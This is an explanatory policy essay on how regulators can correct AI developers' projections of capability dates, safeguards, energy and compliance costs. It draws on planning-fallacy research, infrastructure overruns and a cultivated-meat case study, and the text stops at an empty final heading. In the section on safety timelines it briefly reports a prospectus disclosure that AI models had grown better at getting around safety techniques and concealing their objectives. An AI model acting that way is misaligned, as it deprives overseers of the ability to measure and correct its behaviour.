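# How regulators should discount AI developers' own cost and timeline projections

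## What AI developers project and why regulators depend on it

Companies that build AI systems regularly tell governments what is coming: when a system will reach some level of ability, when a safety method will be ready, how much money and electricity the work will take, and what a proposed rule would cost them. A statement like this is a projection: a developer's account of what will happen, by when or at what cost. Regulators lean on projections because developers hold most of the relevant evidence. They also have reason to be careful, because developers gain or lose by what officials believe. Agencies that pay for roads and railways have long faced the same difficulty, and one of their remedies is to discount, which means correcting a projection for the error that similar projections have shown. (Economists use the same word for reducing the value of future money, a different operation.)

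On 6 March 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sent ten pages to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". By "powerful AI" the company meant a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses every interface available to a person working at a computer, reasons through tasks alone for hours, days or weeks, and operates laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Anthropic also asked for federal staff and classified computers for testing models, tighter controls on chip exports, and a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, which is about 4 percent of the country's generating capacity.

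The date lost some of its caveats between October 2024 and the submission five months later. In his October essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI might come "as early as 2026" but that there were "ways it could take much longer". He called the essay's contents guesses. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* treated the hedge as an admission that he had no clear timeline. The submission kept "could" and "as soon as" but left out "much longer". In its public announcement of the submission, Anthropic cited the essay and wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The submission's first page was even firmer in one respect, saying that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", a term that ends in January 2029. An official could therefore have come away with an earliest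 date, an expected date or a latest date, depending on which passage they read.

Whether the date was right is a separate question that depends partly on how one reads the definition. The date did reach policymakers. When the White House published its plan in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, though this does not show whether the date itself persuaded anyone.

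### Four kinds of projection

The March 2025 date is a capability timeline, a projection of when AI systems will be able to do a particular task. Chief executives and policy staff give such projections to White House offices, legislators, investors and the public, often in the same week. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei urged American policymakers to prepare for powerful AI that could arrive in as little as one to two years. OpenAI had told the same White House office in March 2025 that the American AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence", loosely meaning AI as able as people at most tasks.

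An early projected date helps a developer raise money, hire, and persuade a government to hurry with permits and power lines. A distant date helps a developer that wants to avoid binding rules, since officials have less reason to legislate for something decades off, so capability timelines may not always err early. Some of Anthropic's statements also don't fit a simple account of self-interest. In the submission, it wrote that if evidence showed critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them. *Policy on AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay setting out the company's policy, argues that the risks "are clearly here" and that binding regulation should follow the transparency laws Anthropic had backed until then. A critic can reply that a large company bears testing costs more easily than a small rival does. Whatever the motive, a regulator cannot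 tell from a developer's commercial interest alone whether its timeline errs early or late.

The incentive is easier to see with safety timelines, which project when a method, safeguard or safety commitment will be in place. Developers give these dates to regulators, customers and the public, in published safety policies or around a product launch. An early date helps them because officials who expect a safeguard to be ready in time have less reason to hold the product back. Anthropic gave another reason for caution in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, ahead of a public share sale. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Its ability to measure how well the models' behaviour matches what their makers intend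 "may decline as a result". A safeguard might therefore be late while the tests that would show this become less reliable.

AI developers project their spending, prices and electricity use. Anthropic told the White House that by 2027 training a single leading model would need computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. In an October submission to the White House on energy, OpenAI (2025) called state-by-state processes one of the biggest barriers to building the infrastructure AI needs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout* describes its requests for faster environmental reviews. Projecting high demand helps a developer get permits and transmission lines sooner, and if the demand never comes, other electricity customers may pay for part of the idle capacity. Developers also gain from projecting low prices to their customers. A huge spending projection could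 help or hurt them with investors, who may see it as ambitious or reckless. The sums are large, with Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power totalling roughly $800 billion according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Compliance cost is what a firm must spend to obey a rule. Developers and their trade associations give projections of it to the legislators and agencies considering the rule, and they usually gain by overstating it, because a rule that looks ruinous may never pass. Some of these projections include no figure. According to Verdict, OpenAI warned in a March 2025 submission that fragmented state laws would hinder progress and give China a competitive edge. In October it warned again that state-level regulation could weaken the country's competitiveness. An agency that knows how inflated cost estimates tend to be can correct a number, but it can't apply that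 correction to a general warning about competitiveness.

### What regulators do with the figures

Officials do have sources other than developers. On 30 September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research nonprofit, told a Senate subcommittee that he put the chance of companies automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent (Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). But he gained some of his expertise at a developer, and the current evidence, including unreleased models, internal tests and budgets, stays inside the companies. When Anthropic told the White House that its newest model was getting better at supporting aspects of biological weapons development, it was reporting results from its own tests, which it had checked in voluntary exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes. The company added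 that the government needed to find ways to encourage AI companies to disclose more.

A formal filing does not mean that a regulator has checked its contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

Regulators need developers' projections for practical decisions. An agency that will test advanced models needs testers, secure computers and an agreed method before those models exist, and hiring and writing rules take time. The agency uses the projected date of a capability to decide when to start. If the models arrive later than projected, it has paid some people to wait and may have written rules for a system nobody built. If they arrive earlier, they will be here before anyone can examine them.

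For electricity, the decision is how much capacity to build. Building too much leaves customers paying for idle plants, but Anthropic warned that building too little could push developers to move overseas.

When a developer has promised a safeguard but not finished it, the regulator must decide whether to let the product go ahead based on that promise. An overly early projected date does the most harm in this case. An agency that believes an overly early date for a capability wastes some money, but believing one for a safeguard leaves the public exposed for as long as the delay lasts. Regulators may therefore need to respond in opposite ways to the same error from the same company.

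### Measuring the error

Suppose that in January 2020 six firms each projected that a new plant would open in two years and make 100 tonnes of product a year. The figures below are invented.

| Plant | Years projected | Years taken | Delay ratio | Tonnes delivered per year | Realization rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 90 | 90% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 80 | 80% |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 40 | 40% |
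| D | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 50 | 50% |
| E | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 60 | 60% |
| F | 2 | 12 | 6.0 | 40 | 40% |

The delay ratio is the time an event took, counted from the date of the projection, divided by the projected time. Plant E's owner projected two years and the plant took six, so its delay ratio is 3. The realization rate is the share of a projected quantity that the developer delivered, which for plant E is 60 percent. Across the six plants, the delay ratio averages 2.5 and the realization rate averages 60 percent.

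Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter that remains after removing the bias. These plants took an average of five years instead of the projected two, so the projections had a bias of three years. If an agency had known that average in advance, it could have multiplied every projection by 2.5 and expected each plant after five years. Its errors would then have averaged zero, but plant A would still have opened three years before the corrected date and plant F seven years after it, and no discount could have removed that scatter.

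For many purposes the agency would do better to look at the spread than at the average. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of outcomes fall. The 50th percentile, or median, of the six is three and a half years. But an inspectorate that must be in place before the first plant opens should plan for two years, whatever the average is.

If six firms have already projected plants and a seventh now projects one in two years, the first six are its reference class, meaning a set of past projects or projections similar enough to show how the present one is likely to turn out. Much of the disagreement about discounting is about which reference class to use. A projected date for powerful AI could be compared with earlier AI dates, with other new technologies that had enthusiastic founders, or only with the same company's own record. The first set is small, the second may not resemble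 AI, and the third may hold two or three cases.

### Projections still waiting for their event

The table above is complete, but real records seldom are. In January 2025, the agency would have seen plants A to D open, but not E and F. The projections for E and F would still have been unresolved, meaning that nobody yet knew the final delays. An analyst who counted only the finished plants would have found an average delay ratio of 1.5 and a bias of one year. The true figures, which the agency would learn only much later, are 2.5 and three years.

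Counting only completed projects understates delays, even when developers report honestly. If projects were projected to take two years and are reviewed after five, the completed ones can have a delay ratio (actual time divided by projected time) of at most 2.5. Projects with longer delays are still unfinished, so they are left out. This limit is lower in younger industries, where less time has passed since the projections were made.

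The agency can repair part of the damage in January 2025, because it already knows that plants E and F have passed a ratio of 2.5 and are later than the other four. The median of all six is therefore 1.75, and it will stay the same even if F never opens. The average must be at least 1.83, but the agency can't calculate it until both plants open.

Projections of different ages need one more step. If plant G joined in January 2024, also with a promised time of two years, then a year later it is neither on time nor late. Medical statisticians handle patients who are still alive when a study ends with a standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which also works here. At each delay ratio where a plant opened, the agency takes the plants that it has watched at least that long and that were still pending, and calculates the share that did not open. It then multiplies these shares together. G drops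 out before a ratio of 1.0. At 1.0, one of the remaining six opens, leaving 5/6 pending. At 1.5, two of five open, leaving 5/6 × 3/5 = 1/2. At 2.0, one of three opens, leaving 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. So a third of projections remain unfulfilled after twice the promised time. The analyst who ignored E and F would have put that share at zero.

AI developers' timeline projections are nearly all recent, which makes them hard to score. Anthropic's submission was 21 months old by early December 2026, but its range for the arrival of powerful AI runs to the end of 2027. Observers can argue that powerful AI arrived early or on time, or that it is still pending, but they cannot yet call it late. The submission's wording makes scoring harder still, because "as soon as" gives only the earliest date, and a later arrival would not contradict it.

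Some projections come due within a year, and it then matters who judges whether they were met. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for several days. OpenAI supplied both the definition and the measurement, and Fortune (2026) attributed the result to the company's "own metrics". A tally made today would record a delay ratio of about 1 for the intern and omit the full researcher, which is not due for another fifteen months.

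### Forecast, target and sales claim

Those OpenAI dates also show why it can be hard to tell whether the projection being scored is a forecast, a target or a sales claim. A forecast is what the speaker believes will happen. A target is what the speaker means to bring about, and managers often set targets they expect to miss some of the time, because people get more done under a demanding deadline. A sales claim is meant to win something from the listener, such as investment, customers, permits or a friendlier law.

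Reporters described the same OpenAI livestream differently. The Information described a "very specific prediction" from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* treated the dates as a goal and quoted chief executive Sam Altman as saying "We may totally fail at this goal". Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, wrote that the company was "tracking toward" the dates and noted that OpenAI had finalized its corporate restructuring that same day.

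All of these readings can be correct at once because of Altman's position as chief executive. He sees internal results that outsiders do not, so his date is informative. He also decides how to allocate computers and researchers, so naming a date helps the company meet it. His company has $1.4 trillion of computing to pay for, so the people who might fund it are always in his audience.

AI developers emphasize different things to different audiences. Anthropic gave the White House a near date for powerful AI and a list of recommended government actions. In its prospectus for investors, it devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risk, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever seen from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thought the company was playing the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal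 business. Risk warnings in a prospectus also protect a company against later lawsuits, so it has a reason to include them whatever its executives expect.

Regulators need to know whether a company's date is a target or a forecast, because the two need different corrections. Suppose a company sets targets that it privately expects to hit one time in three. Its record will show a large delay ratio, and an agency that applies this ratio to the company's next target will get a sensible date. If the company then submits an honest forecast, the same correction will make the date years too late. For a capability date, a late estimate is more dangerous than an early one.

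## Why developers' projections miss

Companies that set ambitious targets expect to miss some of them, but developers also miss for other reasons. They forget past delays, or make a figure look better to win approval. Funders and reporters favour the most optimistic of many honest guesses. People also repeat figures without their conditions, and some technical problems stay hidden until a plant or system reaches full size. A regulator needs to know which cause it faces, because a correction that works for one can fail for another.

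### Planning from the inside

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US military, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky compared two ways of making a forecast. Someone who takes what psychologists now call the inside view lists the steps of the project and adds up how long they should take. Someone who takes the outside view asks how long similar projects took. Governments have since turned the outside view into an official method, reference class forecasting. The inside view misses whatever the plan leaves out, such as illness, rework or a late supplier. Even an honest forecaster can commit the planning fallacy, which is believing that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late.

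For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their theses when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. The students also predicted when they would finish "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could". These worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them. The 55.5-day average understates the delay because it leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

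The students' predictions were still useful, because those who predicted later dates tended to finish later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Multiplying every prediction by 1.6 would have removed the bias.

Experience alone did not stop people from underestimating how long their work would take. In a classroom survey by the same researchers, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. People tend to blame each past delay on something that won't happen again. In one experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers had students connect their past experience to the new prediction. In another, observers overestimated how long someone else would take, so outsiders can err in the opposite direction.

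If the planning fallacy explains a developer's misses, we should expect its private schedules to slip about as much as its public ones. We should also expect its staff to give later dates when they have to review their own track record first.

### Shading figures to win approval

A city that wants a railway can get one by understating its cost, whereas a thesis student gains little by misleading a researcher. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared actual construction costs for 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Costs ran over in 86 percent of the projects. After adjusting for inflation, actual costs averaged 28 percent above the estimates overall and 45 percent above them for rail.

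The researchers argued that honest mistakes could not explain the underestimates. Such mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost, and forecasters would learn from them, yet the estimates had not improved in 70 years. Promoters had strong reasons to understate costs and little to fear if they did, so the researchers concluded that lying was the best explanation. They conceded that they had not proved it, since proof would require the forecasters' own accounts. The planning scholar Martin Wachs came closest to providing these when he interviewed people involved in American transit projects. Planners told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly cut a project's projected cost and raised its passenger numbers to please a local elected official. Wachs called most of his evidence circumstantial.

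The thesis students' results weaken both parts of the statistical argument. Their mistakes were presumably honest but still fell mostly on one side, and knowing about past delays did not make them better forecasters. Bent Flyvbjerg later gave more weight to honest error. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018), a reply to critics, describes both "deliberate and non-deliberate" underestimation and calls behavioural bias the root cause. A 2021 passage by Flyvbjerg and Bester, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021), describes planners who keep underestimating the same ordinary difficulties, from geology to market prices.

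Other researchers reject both explanations. TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* quotes Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui as saying that "no evidence at all" supports delusion or deception as the main cause. Among other objections, they argue that overruns should be measured from the signing of contracts rather than from the earlier decision to build. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that decision makers rely on the earlier estimate. They also pointed out that 55 of the 58 Australian projects in one of Love's studies had overruns even when measured from the contract. Both sides therefore accept that costs usually run over, but they disagree about why.

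If forecasters are deliberately skewing their figures, the error should grow with what they stand to gain. The 2002 paper hints at this. Costs overran by 20 percent on roads, less than on rail, and most American highway money reaches the states by formula, while rail projects often compete for grants or votes. But railways and tunnels are also harder to build, so the comparison can't show whether motive or difficulty is responsible. Internal documents are better evidence. If they show that a company's engineers expect a safeguard in three years while its lobbyists promise it in one, the planning fallacy doesn't explain the difference.

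### The boldest of ten honest estimates

Suppose ten firms are developing the same product and each would really need ten years. Their forecasts are honest and not optimistic, but their knowledge is limited, so they estimate 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12 and 13 years. The average is ten, so the group has no bias. An investor then funds the firm that said seven, and newspapers report its date. The product arrives three years late, a delay ratio of 1.4. An agency that hears only from that firm will wrongly conclude that developers are overoptimistic or dishonest.

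This error grows with the number of competing firms. The ten estimates have a standard deviation of two years. If estimates follow a bell curve with that spread around the true duration of ten years, the shortest averages about 8.3 years when three firms compete, 6.9 when ten do and 5.0 when a hundred do. The winner's average delay ratio rises from 1.2 to 2.0, although each firm is as honest and well informed as before. In a real field, some firms would be faster than others. Where those differences are large compared with the errors in the estimates, the firm with the shortest estimate is often the fastest, and the bias shrinks.

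Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, used this mechanism to challenge Flyvbjerg's argument. They treated the listed costs and benefits of 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan as the true values. They then added random, unbiased errors and selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the chosen projects overran their cost estimates by about 15 percent on average. With 50 percent errors, the overrun was about 30 percent. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies had ranged from zero to 50 percent, so selection alone could account for much of the overrun in those studies. The simulation cannot show that it did, and Eliasson and Fosgerau said they had refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

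They also proved that an agency will make the bias worse if it reacts to broken promises by approving only projects that promise more, because a higher bar selects more heavily for estimates that happened to be too optimistic. Choosing by promised results is still better than choosing at random.

An agency needs the losers' estimates to detect selection. If the whole field's projections are right on average and only the winners' miss, selection caused the error. An AI regulator hears mostly from the few companies that raised billions of dollars, and should ask whether they raised the money partly because they projected the earliest dates.

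### Figures that lose their conditions

When Eurotunnel, the company that owns the Channel Tunnel, sold shares to the public in 1987, its directors told investors that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the estimate as a best possible outcome, achievable only with no delays, no changes to safety requirements and no trouble with management, contracts or geology. Investors who took it for an average were in effect deceived. The World Bank found such estimates common enough to name the practice the EGAP principle, for "everything goes according to plan".

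A projection like this holds only if its assumptions, stated or unstated, come true. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Energy, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) calculated what a hypothetical shale oil plant would have to charge to give investors a 15 percent return. If the plant ran at 85 percent of its designed output, it could charge under $40 a barrel. At 50 percent, it would have to charge more than $60. If it ran at only 30 percent for its first three years and at 90 percent from then on, it would still need over $50.

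A developer who quotes $40 for such a plant has made no arithmetic error, and a reporter who repeats the figure has copied it correctly. Cost studies of cultivated meat have the same structure. To identify this kind of error, an official has to redo the original calculation with the conditions that actually held and check whether the result matches what happened. If it does, the projection was sound and the mistake was to quote it without its conditions. Otherwise, the official has to look for another cause.

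Plants often fail to meet conditions like the 85 percent output level. Merrow and colleagues had output records for 43 real plants, and 22 of them were still below 85 percent in the second six months after opening.

### Problems that appear at full scale

Those 43 plants belonged to a sample of 44 that oil, chemical and mineral companies had built in North America. Most used some technology that nobody had yet run commercially. The researchers compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants, made at different stages, with the final cost. They first removed the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and decisions to build a different size of plant. Those factors caused only about a quarter of the underestimation.

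| When engineers made the estimate | Range the industry expected, as % of final cost | Average estimate, as % of final cost | One standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest, during research | 60–140 | 49 | 27–72 |
| Second stage | 70–130 | 62 | 40–85 |
| Third stage | 80–120 | 78 | 63–92 |
| Fourth stage | 90–110 | 83 | 71–95 |
| Last, with detailed engineering complete | 95–105 | 93 | 85–101 |

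The earliest estimates were about half the actual cost, though there were only seven of them. Their errors also varied too much for one multiplier to correct, since doubling every early estimate would have left the figures for some plants far too low and for others too high.

The researchers did much better with a formula based on facts that a planner can know early:

estimated cost ÷ final cost = 1.122 − 0.0030N − 0.0213I − 0.0114S + 0.0011C − 0.0401U

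N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes to technology with no commercial record. I is a score from 0 to 5 for trouble with impurities during development. S is the number of process steps, and C is the percentage of three minor items, such as land and spare parts, that the estimate covers. U measures how much of the project remains unsettled, from 2, when engineers have finished the design and studied the site, to 8, when they have done neither. If the process is still in research, the last coefficient rises from 0.0401 to 0.0636.

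Suppose a plant has six steps and its cost estimate covers one of the three minor items. If the technology is standard, there is no impurity trouble and the design is settled, the formula gives about 1.01, so the estimate needs no correction. If instead half the cost is in unproven technology still in research, with an impurity score of 4 and a score of 7 for unsettled design, the formula gives 0.41, and an official should multiply the estimate by about 2.4.

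The formula accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the ratio and came within 15 percentage points for 94 percent of the estimates. The researchers had fitted it to these same plants, and they warned that other projects might behave differently. They found a similar pattern in output. Between the seventh and twelfth months, the plants averaged 72 percent of their intended production. Each process step that was new to commercial use lowered that figure by almost ten percentage points, and handling solids rather than liquids or gases lowered it by about eighteen.

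When a plant recycles its materials, small amounts of impurities can build up and corrode the equipment. The engineers then have to add a cleaning step or use a more expensive alloy, and neither was in the estimate because nobody knew the plant would need it.

If unproven technology causes the errors in projections, they should be larger for newer technology and shrink as engineering work proceeds, regardless of the audience. RAND found both patterns. The builders it studied were also private companies that didn't have to persuade a legislature, although project teams may have wanted to impress their own managers. An AI safety method that has worked only on small research models resembles a process that has run only in a laboratory. Its developer may be honest about the date and still be unable to foresee what will go wrong in a full-size system.

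### What a listener can learn from an interested speaker

A regulator who ignores a developer's projected date because the developer wants an early date believed will usually waste information. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in 1982 in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They studied what game theorists call cheap talk, which is statements that the speaker can make without penalty and the listener cannot check.

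Suppose a developer knows exactly when its system will arrive, while the agency knows only that every date in the next ten years is equally likely. The agency wants to prepare for the true date, but the developer wants it to prepare for a date one year earlier. The agency cannot simply add a year to the announced date, because a developer expecting the system in year 6 would then announce year 4, so that the agency prepared for year 5. Once the agency realised this, it would add two years, the developer would announce year 3, and exact dates would soon be uninformative.

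Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "early" or "late". The agency takes "early" to mean within seven years and prepares for the midpoint, 3.5, and it takes "late" to mean between seven and ten years and prepares for 8.5. A developer whose system will arrive in year 7 wants the agency to prepare for year 6, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either word. A developer with an earlier system does better by saying "early", and one with a later system does better by saying "late", so both have a reason to tell the truth.

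The developer's statement reduces the standard deviation of the agency's error from 2.9 years to about 1.8. A truthful exact date would have reduced it to zero. How much the agency learns depends on how far apart the two sides' preferences are. The developer's statements could separate three bands of dates if it wanted the agency to be only half a year early, but they would convey nothing if it wanted two and a half years or more.

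A correction factor is less reliable when firms can adjust their projections in response to it. Thesis students who don't know that a researcher multiplies their predicted completion times by 1.6 will keep making the same mistake, and the factor will keep working. But suppose a firm expects a plant to cost $150 million and reports $100 million to win approval. The agency finds that past costs ran 50 percent over projections, so it multiplies by 1.5. The next time, the firm reports $67 million, and the agency arrives at $100 million again. An honest competitor that reports its true $150 million gets an official estimate of $225 million, which gives it a reason to underreport too.

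Honest firms can also make a correction factor inaccurate by applying it themselves. Merrow and colleagues noticed that some companies had begun adding allowances based on the RAND results to their own estimates, so an official who applied the formula again would correct the same estimate twice. An agency that publishes a factor should therefore check how the next round of projections changes. If firms respond to a multiplier of 1.5 by cutting their reported costs by a third, and their plants cost as much as before, the agency has good evidence of strategic misstatement, and a larger multiplier will only lead firms to cut their reported costs again.

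## Cultivated meat: forecasts against results

Producers grow cultivated meat from animal cells instead of raising and slaughtering animals. Developers have announced dates and prices for many years, and enough of those dates have passed to check them. Like the plants that did worst in the RAND study, cultivated meat depends on process steps that nobody had run commercially.

A producer takes cells from an animal, selects ones that keep dividing, and puts them in a bioreactor, a tank that holds them at about 37°C in a liquid called growth medium. The medium contains sugar, amino acids and proteins such as albumin and growth factors, which the animal's body would otherwise supply. The producer later harvests the cells and often blends them with plant protein. Medium is expensive partly because dividing cells use glucose inefficiently, tending to get only 2 units of usable energy from each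 molecule, of a theoretical maximum of 38. *Preliminary Techno-Economic Assessment of Animal Cell-Based Meat* (2020), a University of California, Davis study, found that medium was by far the largest operating expense. The tanks are expensive because everything has to stay sterile. Animal cells grow slowly and have no immune system around them, so bacteria that get in can outgrow them and ruin the batch.

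### Ninety projections that came due

Dullaghan (2021), in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, collected 273 public projections about cultivated meat for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Journalists at the magazine Mother Jones had compiled 186 of them, mostly from companies and a few from researchers. Another 11 came from a group that evaluates animal charities, and Dullaghan found the other 76 while working on a related project. By January 2022, the projected dates had passed for 90 projections about the meat being on sale. Ten were right, and the other 80 all overestimated how much would be on sale.

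The correct forecasts are less impressive than they look. Dullaghan listed nine that had come true by 2021. Three gave only a minimum wait, which a long delay cannot prove wrong. For example, the Israeli company Aleph Farms said in December 2018 that its product was at least two years from sale. The other six came true because a private members' club in Singapore sold two dishes of chicken nuggets, about 70 percent cultivated, for roughly $17 on 19 December 2020. One of the six was an announcement by Eat Just, the Californian company that made the nuggets, that it would sell them that week. Eat Just lost money on the sale, and by October 2021 the club had taken the nuggets off the menu, citing production delays. If nobody had sold any cultivated meat until American restaurants started in 2023, all six forecasts would have been wrong.

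Dullaghan scored each projection once its date had passed, whether or not the product had appeared. This avoids counting only finished projects, but a tally of right and wrong projections doesn't measure how late the late ones were. For some of them, the delay can be worked out. Dullaghan drew nine of the failed sales projections at random, and six of those came from companies. UPSIDE Foods, formerly Memphis Meats, first served its chicken in a restaurant in July 2023 (Harvey 2026, *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*). AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* describes the Israeli companies Aleph Farms and SuperMeat as still preparing to launch in mid-2026.

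| Company and date | Projection | Result | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis Meats, January 2016 | On the market within five years | First restaurant, July 2023 | 1.5 |
| SuperMeat, January 2018 | On supermarket shelves within three years | Not launched by mid-2026 | Over 2.7 |
| Eat Just, February 2018 | First product on shelves by the end of 2018 | First sale, December 2020 | 3.2 |
| Memphis Meats, March 2018 | On high-end restaurant menus by 2019 | First restaurant, July 2023 | 3.0 |
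| Aleph Farms, December 2018 | Steak ready to sell within two years | Not launched by mid-2026 | Over 3.5 |
| Eat Just, February 2019 | Nuggets on sale in Asia during 2019 | First sale, December 2020 | 2.1 |

The median ratio is about 3, but it comes from projections that had already failed, so applying it to a new projection would overcorrect. The ratios also vary widely. An official who tripled the five years that Memphis Meats gave in 2016 would have expected its chicken in 2031, more than seven years after it arrived. Eat Just's two entries show how a forecast launch date can move back as it approaches. In February 2018 the company expected to be selling within the year, and in February 2019 it expected the same.

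Dullaghan warned that the 273 predictions were probably not representative, because nobody had searched for them systematically. Many were too vague to score with confidence, and few included a probability. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who commented on the results, suspected publication bias, because people who think a technology is impossible rarely give a date for it. Several companies also appear more than once, so some of the 80 misses come from the same delay. The pandemic may have held up products due in 2020 or 2021, but it doesn't explain why Eat Just missed its 2019 date.

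These weaknesses make the 89 percent failure rate unreliable as a figure for the whole industry, but they weaken the finding about the direction of the misses less. If the 80 misses amounted to only ten independent ones, each as likely to be late as early, all ten would fall on the same side about once in 512 tries. How far ahead people forecast also mattered, since nobody in the dataset who looked more than seven years ahead got a sales date right.

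### Two estimates of the cost

The companies also projected prices. In 2018, Memphis Meats aimed to match the price of grocery store meat, $3 to $4 a pound, by 2021. The dataset includes 28 projections that cultivated meat would cost no more than ordinary meat. Three had come due by 2021, and all three were wrong. Most of the others named years between 2024 and 2031. By 2024, two detailed studies had reached very different conclusions about the cost.

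The first forecast, *TEA of cultivated meat* (Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard, 2021), modelled a factory making 10,000 tonnes of ground meat a year in 2030. A TEA, or techno-economic analysis, uses an engineering model to estimate what a process would cost. CE Delft, a Dutch consultancy, produced the study with data from companies in the field. The Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, commissioned it with GAIA, a Belgian animal rights group. *Cost price of cultured meat can be cut greatly*, in Vakblad Voedingsindustrie, reported that cultivated meat then cost 100 to 10,000 times as much as conventional meat, and that proteins in the culture medium, above all albumin, were the main cost in the basic scenarios.

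The lowest cost estimate was the one that circulated. Good Food Institute's *New studies further the case for cultivated meat over conventional meat* gave it as $5.66 a kilogram. CE Delft corrected the study in November 2021, and the institute's *New studies show cultivated meat can have massive environmental benefits* gives the revised figure as $6.43, before any manufacturer or retail markup. That page's headline presents the meat as able to be cost-competitive by 2030 but omits the conditions. FoodNavigator-USA's *When will cell-cultured meat reach price parity with conventional meat?* (2021) lists what producers would need: denser cultures, food-grade medium and equipment, much cheaper proteins, and investors willing to wait longer for a return.

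In *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat* (2021), David Humbird, a process engineering consultant, started from the cell's biology and concluded that cultured meat would probably remain too expensive to be food. He estimated a cost of $37 a kilogram for one design and $51 for another. The two sides differed mainly in what they expected to be possible.

| | CE Delft's low-cost case | Humbird |
|---|---|---|
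| Density of the culture | Rises well above current levels | Stays limited, because cells grow slowly and their own waste inhibits them |
| Tanks and plant | Cheaper food-grade equipment, with the plant costing $250 million instead of $450 million | Stirring damages cells, which limits tank size, and protection from microbes keeps the plant expensive |
| Ingredients | Proteins and growth factors become far cheaper | Amino acids and growth factors of sufficient purity remain expensive |
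| Cost per kilogram | $5.66, later $6.43 | $37 or $51 |

*Entomoculture*, a cost study of meat from insect cells, retraces how CE Delft arrived at its low figure. With low ingredient prices and efficient use of the growth medium, the meat still cost about $149 a kilogram. CE Delft then changed its assumptions about culture density, the length of each production run, cell volume and protein prices, "albeit rather optimistically", and reached $5.66. Outsiders cannot reproduce the calculation because it relies on companies' private data.

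That is a 26-fold cut in cost. If the four changes contributed equally, each would divide the cost by about 2.3, and a producer who managed only three would make meat at nearly $13 a kilogram. If each change had a 70 percent chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all four happening would be about 24 percent.

The low price also depends heavily on patient investors. A factory that makes 10 million kilograms a year and costs $450 million has to earn $11.25 on every kilogram to repay its builders in four years, before paying for interest or medium. If the factory costs $250 million, the figure is $6.25, which is still more than the full $5.66. Repaying that $250 million over twenty years adds only $1.25 per kilogram. So even complete success in the laboratory would not have delivered the low price if investors had required quick repayment.

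The two studies conflict less than their totals suggest. In its summary, CE Delft described the reductions as feasible but said they had to cover nearly every aspect of the business. Humbird explained why several of them would be hard. An official who reads the $6.43 as a conditional projection can check its conditions every year, starting with culture density and the price of albumin.

### Believer Meats

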